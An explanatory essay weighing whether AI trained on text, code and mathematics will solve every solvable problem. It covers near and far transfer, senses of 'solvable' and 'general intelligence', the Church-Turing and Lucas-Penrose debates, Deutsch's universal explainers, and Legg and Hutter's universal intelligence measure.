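# Whether problem-solving ability transfers across domains, and whether AI will solve every solvable problem

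## The claim and what it depends on

Transfer is improvement on one task caused by learning another. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because AI companies train their models largely on text, code and mathematics but promise results in medicine, energy and economic growth. These promises depend on a seldom-stated inference that a machine, once intelligent enough, will solve any problem that human thought can solve, and that large goals such as health or welfare will follow.

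Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has given the shortest version of the claim: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes the remark from a Wall Street Journal profile, in which Hassabis also said he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. He sees "hard things, but not impossible things" in curing cancer.

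There is a serious argument that AI will solve every solvable problem. Brains are physical things that solve problems by processing information, and nobody has found a kind of information processing that a brain can do and a computer cannot. So for any problem people can solve, there should be a program that solves it. Programmers do not have to write that program by hand, since training keeps producing systems that handle new kinds of task. If a machine became as good as a good scientist, its owners could also run thousands of copies day and night. If progress continues, machines will eventually solve every problem that people could have solved, most of them sooner. Since ill health and poverty consist largely of unsolved problems, much of both should disappear.

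That argument has three steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Some machine could solve any problem that people can solve.
2. A machine trained mostly on other problems will solve it.
3. Solving it achieves the goal.

The search for a drug to treat a disease shows how one step can hold while the next fails. Suppose that some drug-sized molecule would stop the disease. The number of such molecules is astronomical but finite, so a machine that made and tested each in turn would eventually find the right one, and step one holds. A model trained on text, code and mathematics might still not find it, because finding it may depend on how one protein behaves in living tissue, which no laboratory has measured and which skill at algebra cannot reveal. Even if step two also holds, and the model proposes a molecule that shrinks tumours as the chemists hoped, patients may not live longer, because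 tumour size is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal people actually want. A drug that does lengthen lives will still not help patients whose hospitals cannot afford it.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Hassabis also runs, shows how long it can take to get from accurate predictions to a drug tested in people. It split off from DeepMind in 2021 to make medicines using AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company has raised about $2.7 billion from outside investors. The company says its newest platform is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of a protein binding a drug-like molecule. In October 2026, five years after the split, it was still planning its first human trial, though this doesn't suggest that its drugs will fail.

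### Three senses of "solvable"

Some problems are solvable in the sense that people have already solved them, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem and developing a smallpox vaccine. A problem is solvable in principle if a solution exists and some finite procedure would find it, whatever resources that takes. Perfect play in chess is solvable in principle because the rules allow only finitely many positions. A program that searched them all could find the best move in each, but no computer comes near to finishing the search. A problem is solvable in practice if someone can find a solution with the time, computing power, data and experiments available.

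People switch between these senses of "solvable" without noticing. When a model solves a problem that people have already solved, its training text may have contained the answer, so its success is weak evidence that it can solve new ones. Arguments about what computers can do in general mostly establish that a problem can be solved in principle, which helps a patient only if it can also be solved in practice.

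A public quarrel between Hassabis and Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, is partly about this. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) reports both sides. LeCun said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. Hassabis answered that the architecture of a general system is "capable of learning anything computable" given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and current AI models both approximate such a system. LeCun and three co-authors then replied in a paper (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that even if Hassabis is right about unlimited resources, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

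Both statements can be true, since one is about principle and the other about practice. Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. The reply also proves less than it seems to, because most of the "possible problems" in that vast space are arbitrary, patternless functions that nobody wants computed. A tiny fraction of the space could still contain every problem people care about.

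### Near and far transfer

A domain is a family of tasks that share knowledge and methods, such as algebra, contract law or protein design. Transfer is near when the tasks are similar, as when practice on quadratic equations helps with cubic ones, and far when they are dissimilar, as when practice on equations helps someone find the flaw in a contract. The boundary between near and far transfer is not sharp.

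Step two depends mostly on far transfer, which is harder to test in machines than in people. A researcher usually knows roughly what a schoolchild has studied, but a language model has trained on a large part of everything ever written. A task that looks remote from its training may therefore be in distribution, meaning similar to something in the training data. Apparent far transfer may then be near transfer from a document that nobody knew was in that data.

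### Three meanings of "general intelligence"

General intelligence most often means good performance across many tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define a system as more general the more kinds of goals it can reach and the more varied the settings in which it can reach them. They add that any single score for generality would depend on arbitrary choices about how much each goal counts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one attempt to grade breadth anyway, a five-level scale whose top level covers all human cognitive tasks in all domains.

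Psychologists often mean instead that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single general factor (g) accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

The third meaning is efficient learning of new tasks. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill alone is poor evidence of this ability, because engineers with unlimited training data can give a system as much skill as they like. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and probably could have learned much else. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may reflect the intelligence of its programmers.

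A system can have any one of these without the others. For example, a look-up table large enough to hold a good reply to anything a person might type would perform well at every typed task but could not learn anything. The philosopher Tim Maudlin revived this old example in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). An infant is close to the reverse of the table, as it learns very fast but can do almost nothing yet.

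*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that g, the general factor found when abilities correlate, describes how scores vary across a population, not a property of a single system. A hundred weak programs could show a strong general factor if each were slightly better than the last at everything.

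The same paper offers a measure that works for one individual. If ψ(h) is the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves, its capability is the area under the curve of ψ, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. Its generality is how abruptly the curve falls. A fully general agent solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it. In the paper's worked example, two agents have the same average score, 0.625. One solves easy problems reliably but drops off sharply on harder ones. The other is inconsistent at every difficulty and fails every problem in one subdomain, so it is less general. On a real letter-series completion test, one human subject measured as more general but less capable than the program they were compared with.

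How much a piece of evidence counts depends on these distinctions. The article that Daily Nous was discussing, a comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, argued that current language models already have general intelligence. To the objection that models need far more data than children do, they replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. That is a fair answer if general intelligence means performance. It doesn't resolve the objection for step two, because there is often little data on a disease with no treatment, and a system that learns slowly may never get enough.

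### How a language model is made and tested

Developers build a current language model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. A program shows the model a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Predicting how a doctor's note continues requires some knowledge of medicine as well as grammar. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AI became general at this stage, when it acquired language, even though the early models were weak.

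In supervised fine-tuning, the model then imitates worked examples, such as good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces imitation with trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to accepted answers more likely. This works well for checkable tasks, whose results someone can judge correct or incorrect quickly, cheaply and reliably, such as calculating a number in mathematics or writing a program that must pass tests. It works much less well for judgement tasks, such as assessing whether a school reform worked, because the quality of the result depends on expert opinion or becomes clear only after a long delay. RLVR therefore gives models far more practice in some domains than in others, and step two depends on the gains transferring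 to other domains.

Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known right answers and a scoring rule. Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they are easy to repeat and the same for everyone. He also warns that developers who optimise for one score take shortcuts on whatever it leaves out. Winning entries on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, are often useless on the real version of the problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly caution that a high IQ test score does not establish that a machine has broad ability, and that one absurd mistake does not rule it out.

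### What models can do in late 2026

The best AI models can now solve some research problems that experts had left open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. An Anthropic engineer also gave the model an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of the release, reports that the model ran more than a thousand subordinate agents for eight days and delivered a system that starts up on a laptop. Yet Mowshowitz finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026) that models still cannot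 learn from experience.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, gives the fullest description of this uneven, or jagged, ability. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He chose tests outside the usual area of coding. From a single instruction, the model turned a small USB keyboard into a games console with six games, though Mollick could find no public instructions for how to do this. Told to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and designed a newsletter for equipment salespeople. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan.

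The model had weaknesses in other areas. Mollick asked for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident readings of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. In another trial, it built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. 新智元 reports that when Mollick told it to stop adding worlds and polish the existing ones, its agents wrote 87,000 words of regulations for themselves, and the number of new worlds fell from hundreds a day to about a dozen.

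In April 2025, Mollick used the phrase "Jagged AGI" for models so unreliable that it often took an expert to know where they worked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nineteen months later, he writes that the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors. The gaps have moved towards taste, judgement and knowing when to stop, which are almost by definition judgement tasks.

All this evidence comes from Mollick's own tests, on tasks he picked, with no human experts doing the same work for comparison. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to run the model and check. Mollick admits that he sometimes cannot tell a weakness in the model from a difference in taste or a badly specified request. He also stopped the business experiment before it had a customer. The goal was the $20,000, and a professor's good opinion of the plan was a proxy for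 reaching it. The model's own estimate of the chance of success was 20 to 40 per cent.

### Where the views part

Three competing views of generality could explain results like these. On the universality view, which Hassabis defends, brains and computers can both in principle learn anything computable, so machines can in principle solve any problem that people can. On the single-ability view, problems that look different require much the same mental work, so a machine that becomes good at that work becomes good in nearly every domain. On the assembly view, a broad system is a large collection of separate skills, each with its own data and practice, and current models are broad because their training was broad. Goldfeder and colleagues lean towards this view when they argue that AI should specialise.

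The universality view concerns step one and is compatible with either of the other two views. The single-ability and assembly views are rival accounts of step two, and they make different predictions about a capable model working in a domain that its training barely touched. If there is a single ability, the model should become competent quickly, from few examples. If generality is assembled, the model should stay weak until somebody gathers the data and builds the practice problems. The two views also differ on why models' scores on different benchmarks rise together, and on whether skill from checkable tasks will carry over to judgement tasks. Neither view establishes how many problems are out of reach because of cost, missing data or slow experiments. None of the three views settles step three, since a machine could be general in every sense and still give people solutions that bring them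 no closer to their goal.

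## The argument that computers can solve whatever people can

The universality view comes with an argument for step one, that some machine could solve any problem people can solve. It has three premises:

1. The brain is a physical system, and whatever a person works out, they work out by physical processes in it.
2. A universal computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as anyone needs.
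3. An accurate enough simulation of a brain that solves a problem would solve it too.

If all three are true, then for anything a brain can work out, some program can work it out as well.

Few scientists dispute the first premise. The third is easier to satisfy than it looks, because the simulation doesn't have to track every molecule. People solve problems after coffee, after a bad night's sleep and with a headache, so their solutions can't depend on fine physical detail that changes from minute to minute. A simulated chemist only has to be as good at chemistry as the original, even though their thoughts might soon differ.

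Most of the dispute is about the second premise. One common doubt is that some abilities, such as mathematical insight or love, may need special tissue that no computer has. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, replies in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch* that such tissue could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and the concentrations of chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would therefore do the same job. This reply is persuasive if a device can compute those things, but the second premise is itself about whether it can.

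### Turing's machine

The idea of a universal computer comes from a 1936 paper by Alan Turing, written when a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing wanted to know whether a mechanical method could tell, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. To prove that no such method exists, he first had to define "mechanical method" exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* informally describes a mechanical method as a finite set of exact instructions that produces its result in finitely many steps. A person could follow it with only pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity.

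Turing replaced the person with an imaginary machine. It has a paper tape of unlimited length, which it reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the symbol on the square and the machine's current state, a rule specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing argued that this is enough to copy any person doing a calculation. The symbols a person can recognise, the squares they can take in at a glance and their possible states of mind are all limited in number, so the machine can reproduce each step of their work with one or more steps of its own.

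A rule table is a finite piece of text, so it can be written on a tape. Turing described a universal machine that reads another machine's table from its tape and does whatever that machine would have done. Ordinary computers work on the same principle, which is why one laptop can play chess and do accounts without a change of hardware.

The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every mechanical method in this sense. Alonzo Church proposed an equivalent definition in the same year, using different mathematics. Logicians disagree about whether anyone could prove the thesis, since it relates an informal idea to an exact one. They accept it anyway, largely because every serious attempt to define a mechanical method has led to the same set of functions.

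There are precisely stated problems that no Turing machine can solve. One is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always got this right. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then loops forever if H's output is "stops" and stops if it is "runs forever". H's output for D would be wrong, so H cannot exist. Nobody has a method that works for every program either, so this result is no reason to think that people can solve problems that machines can't.

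### From clerks to brains

The second premise needs separate support because it is about physical systems, while the Church-Turing thesis is about a clerk who follows rules. Searle (2002) missed this when he wrote that "it follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds similar claims in Daniel Dennett and in Paul and Patricia Churchland, and objects that Turing's results leave open whether a brain can do something that no rule-following clerk could reproduce. Piccinini, in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, traces the mistake back as far as the mathematician John von Neumann. The agreement between rival definitions of computability doesn't support the premise either, because they all define what a clerk can do.

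The argument depends on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram put forward independently in 1985. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) discusses a version in which a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Deutsch saw that a Turing machine could not simulate every such system perfectly, because a continuously varying quantity can take values that no Turing machine can write out. He described a universal quantum computer intended to do so. Both versions are claims about the laws of physics, so physicists might one day refute them.

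Theorists have described physical systems that would do things no Turing machine can. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation, started from certain computable conditions, leads to behaviour that no Turing machine can calculate. Nobody knows whether those conditions are physically possible. István Németi and his colleagues imagine an observer who leaves a computer running on Earth and flies into a rotating black hole. Gravity slows the observer's time so much that the computer's endless run fits into a finite part of the observer's life. If the computer is set to signal when a program stops, the observer will learn whether it ever does.

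In 2015, Toby Cubitt and two co-authors proved that no algorithm can tell, for every description of how the atoms in an idealised material interact, whether there is a gap between the material's lowest energy and the next. This is less of a problem for the argument than it seems, because a computer might still be able to simulate each of these materials step by step. Similarly, a computer can run any program, even though it has no general way to tell whether the program will stop.

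Copeland and Shagrir conclude that there is "not a shred of evidence" against even the strongest version of the physical thesis, but that it would be premature to assert it. The argument about problem-solving is somewhat stronger, because its premise has to hold only for brains, and none of these exotic systems is much like a brain. The premise is still an unproven claim about physics, though it is probably true.

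### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, used a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that no computer can solve everything people can. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, stated exactly enough that a machine could check every step. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, Gödel constructed a sentence G about numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That would amount to proving that G is false, so F would contradict itself. Since F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

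In a 1961 paper quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), Lucas treated every machine as a concrete instance of a formal system. For any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is then a sentence that the machine cannot prove but that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

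The standard reply to Lucas is that Gödel's reasoning shows a person only that G is true *if* F is consistent, which F can also prove. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, points out that no mechanical procedure can tell in general which machines are consistent. Lucas therefore has to assume that people can do this by non-mechanical means, which is what he set out to prove.

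If Lucas's method is instead mechanical, it leads to inconsistency, as Cheng shows in a short proof that builds on Krajewski's *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*. Suppose a computable procedure takes any consistent machine and returns a sentence that the machine does not produce. Suppose also that the collection of all the sentences it ever returns is consistent. Since the procedure is computable, some machine produces exactly this collection. Given that machine, the procedure must return a sentence outside the collection, but everything it returns is inside. The collection is therefore inconsistent, so anyone who mechanically outdid every consistent machine would contradict themselves.

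Penrose's later version uses self-knowledge. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* describes a mathematician who supposes that some formal system F captures all their reasoning. The mathematician knows that their reasoning is sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the assumption that they are F. They can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, so F did not capture all their reasoning.

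The weak point is the mathematician's claim to know that their own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians publish false proofs, and the contradiction doesn't arise for a program that sometimes makes mistakes. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing had already suggested giving up consistency as the obvious way to avoid it. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) adds that mathematicians choose which assumptions to start from. That choice is fallible and follows no exact method of calculation, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from making it too.

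Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, applies the argument to Penrose himself with the sentence "Penrose will never affirm this statement". Penrose cannot affirm it without contradicting himself, but another person or a computer program easily can. Nobody would infer from this that Penrose has a worse mind than the program.

Cheng reports that most philosophers and logicians are unconvinced by Lucas and Penrose's argument, though they disagree about exactly what is wrong with it. The philosopher Raatikainen counts Gödel and Turing among the critics. The argument also concerns an idealised mathematician with endless time. A real mathematician writes down only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and some program could print exactly those.

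### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch goes well beyond step one. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he defends this against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if brains are only too slow or short of memory, people can use computers, as they have used pencil and paper for centuries. If no amount of speed or memory would help, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch equates with belief in the supernatural.

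The second half of that reply is weak, because something could be explicable to one kind of mind but not to another. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human intellect if someone changed it neuron by neuron, so apes mainly lack the program. But if a brain can be good enough hardware and still be unable to explain anything, then good hardware doesn't guarantee that the human program can explain everything.

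Patel pressed Deutsch on the differences between people. By Patel's figures, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people fail at tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they lack knowledge and motivation, much like a man who says he would love to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents may respond, without realising it, to some trait that the twins share. He also allows that mental "software" can be genetic without being fixed for life. This makes his view compatible with almost any result from a twin study, so such studies neither refute it nor give much reason to believe it.

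Deutsch expects a real AI to be a universal explainer too, and therefore a person. He guesses that this ability arrives in a single jump, as he thinks it did in human evolution. On this view, a chatbot could get steadily better at sounding like a person without getting any closer to being a real AI.

Deutsch has applied the same view to language models. On Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast that predates the models of 2026, he said that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast and are going in "a great direction", but that this is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. In his view, a brain, a chess engine and a language model are "all the same" as hardware but differ in their programs, and an AGI is the one kind of program that nobody understands even in principle. He expects the sign of progress to be a theory of what general intelligence is, rather than a machine's behaviour.

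Yet Deutsch has agreed that a machine's achievement could settle the matter. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him whether a future GPT-8 would show general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity, the problem of uniting quantum theory with gravitation, and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes." Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that such a model might still not master many other topics. Deutsch can dismiss that objection if generality arrives all at once, but otherwise even a spectacular solution in one field is weak evidence of ability in others.

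The story matters to Deutsch because he thinks that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). By that standard, solving two open problems in theoretical physics, as Claude Fable 5.2 did, would not show general intelligence unless the model also had its own reasons for picking them. But the solutions do make it hard to maintain that language models only imitate. Whether a machine chose its problem also makes no difference to a patient who needs the drug it found.

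### Finite minds, and minds that don't understand

Deutsch's reply to Rees assumes that people can always add speed and memory. A universal Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but every brain and computer is finite. If understanding some theory meant keeping a million interacting parts in mind at once, a shortage of memory would put it out of reach just as surely as a missing faculty would. Deutsch answers that people make more memory as they need it, starting with paper, and that they could speed up their own thinking with any technology faster than the brain.

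Patel doubts that brains are so easy to expand, and storing a thought outside the brain is different from having it. A team could divide up and check a proof too long for anyone to read in a lifetime without any member understanding why the theorem is true. Deutsch grants that some versions of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. These limits count against the claim that people can explain everything, but not against step one, because people's memories and lives are finite too, and a machine only has to match what people can do.

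Searle's best-known argument is about understanding. He imagines himself carrying out the steps of a program for understanding Chinese, and points out that he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He argues that following rules for handling symbols is not enough to give the symbols meaning. But he also accepts that a computer can simulate the brain's operations. If so, a simulated oncologist that understood nothing could still recommend the same treatment as a real one.

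Turing wrote that his planned computer would handle problems that clerks could solve by "working to fixed rules, and without understanding". A clerk with enough paper could work through every step of a weather forecast without knowing that it had anything to do with the weather. So being able to run any program does not make someone able to explain anything. Deutsch agrees, which is why he thinks AGI needs a special kind of program. But then he can't use the universality of computers as evidence that people are universal explainers, and has to defend that claim separately.

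### How little step one promises

These objections don't refute step one, but step one is a weaker claim than it sounds. For any single problem whose answer can be written down, some program prints that answer. If a drug would cure a disease and its formula could be written down, a program that prints the formula exists, but it doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which program it is. The argument from brains is stronger because it implies that some program could work out the answer. It still doesn't show how to write that program, how much it would cost to run or when it might be ready.

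It also doesn't follow that one program can solve every problem. Different problems may need different programs, just as different locks need different keys. A chess engine, for example, runs on a universal computer but can only play chess. A simulated brain would be as versatile as the original, so that one program would cover many domains. But the leading AI companies train their models on text, code and mathematics instead of simulating brains, and the universality of computers is equally compatible with a trained model that masters every field and with one that fails outside a few.

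## The argument that one general ability works in every domain

The single-ability view holds that skill at the mental work many problems share carries over to nearly every domain. The main evidence for it comes from human evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains on problems such as finding food and outwitting rivals, yet people with those brains prove theorems and have flown to the Moon. Genes can't contain instructions for building rockets, because building them never helped our ancestors have more children. So the ability people use to build rockets must have evolved for other problems and also work on problems very different from those.

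Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is the best-known defender of this argument. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, compares people with animals that excel at one thing. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can descend miles into the sea, but neither could survive the other's dive. People have designed machines that outdo both animals, although their distant ancestors rarely built anything harder to make than a spear.

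The argument from many achievements to one ability works only if different tasks involve the same mental work. For example, sailing a ship and forging a sword both involve breaking a long job into stages and correcting movements as they happen, so a brain that improved at those two things would improve at both trades. People who hold this view think that most people underestimate this overlap because they can see how a ship differs from a sword but can't see the mental work.

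Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the kind of learning they mean with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each shop, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps plan the streets of another town. The single-ability view is right only if much of human learning is like Beth's.

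### Why chimpanzees count for more than IQ

Yudkowsky and others who argue this way put more weight on the comparison between people and chimpanzees than on IQ tests. The general factor in IQ scores, g, describes only how people differ, so an ability that everyone had in equal measure would not show up in it. Similarly, timing a thousand pigeons would show which were fastest but little about how birds fly, because every pigeon has wings. Comparing a pigeon with a mouse would show more about flight.

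People share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains roughly three times as large. The two species differ much more in what they can learn, across algebra, navigation, law and thousands of other subjects. Most of these subjects are too recent for natural selection to have shaped a separate ability for each. A limited set of changes, perhaps a larger brain with better ways of learning, seems to have improved people's ability to learn all of them. If evolution could produce such a general ability without selecting for skill at algebra, AI developers might be able to as well.

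This is good evidence that an ability to learn very different things can exist. It is weaker evidence about how far such an ability reaches, because a list of human achievements leaves out any problem that no human mind could solve. Some limits are already plain. No person plays chess as well as the best programs, and cleverness is little help in reversing a secure cryptographic hash, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo.

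The argument also doesn't establish which machines have the ability. People use the same intelligence to play Go and to draft contracts. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players but could not have written a sentence. So a machine can lack general intelligence and still succeed at a task that people use it for. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

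### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known attempt at such a theory is by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and then defined it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing.

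In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, keeping both coins if it is right. With fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, and guessing either zero or two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good learner will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

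Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves.
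- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, the agent earns rewards by alternating between two buttons. The second is the coin game with biased coins, and the third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and real complexities would be much larger.

| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
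|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Biased coins | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The learner's score is 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.28. The chess program gets about 0.07, although it plays perfect chess. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learning program. That program keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, then takes the best one nine times in ten and a random one otherwise.

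The weights must be unequal, because equal weights over infinitely many environments would not give a finite sum. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The dispute matters because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner does better than any other on average if all possible patterns count equally.

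The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world, favours the simpler ones that fit its observations, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter proved that it eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. One fixed method, with no specialist knowledge, could therefore in theory master games, prediction and planning. This is the best formal support for the single-ability view, but no computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

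The measure also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but even a few bits can reverse a ranking. If the language in the example had chess built in, chess might have a complexity of 1, the coins 4 and the buttons 5. The chess program would then score 0.51 and the learner 0.16. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes more generally that a suitable choice of machine can make any agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, accordingly treat the score as relative to a chosen machine. The problem may be mild in ordinary use, since Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical test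 and got similar results after small changes to the machine.

A bigger problem for medicine or economics is that the score depends mostly on simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits determine almost all of an agent's score. A living cell is presumably far more complex than that, so a machine could score very well and still be useless for finding drugs. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

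### General methods and text prediction

A more practical argument for the single-ability view comes from how language models are trained. During pretraining, one model has to predict medical notes, court judgments and computer programs with a limited number of parameters. Keeping track of who did what, or working out what follows from an "if", reduces its errors in all of them. Training should therefore favour such shared skills over tricks that help with only one subject, and a model that has learned enough shared skills should cope with subjects it has rarely seen.

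Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. A compressor is equivalent to a predictor, because the better a program predicts the next piece of data, the fewer bits it needs to record it. Legg and Hutter's measure also connects prediction with short descriptions, but it covers every computable environment, which a company's training data does not.

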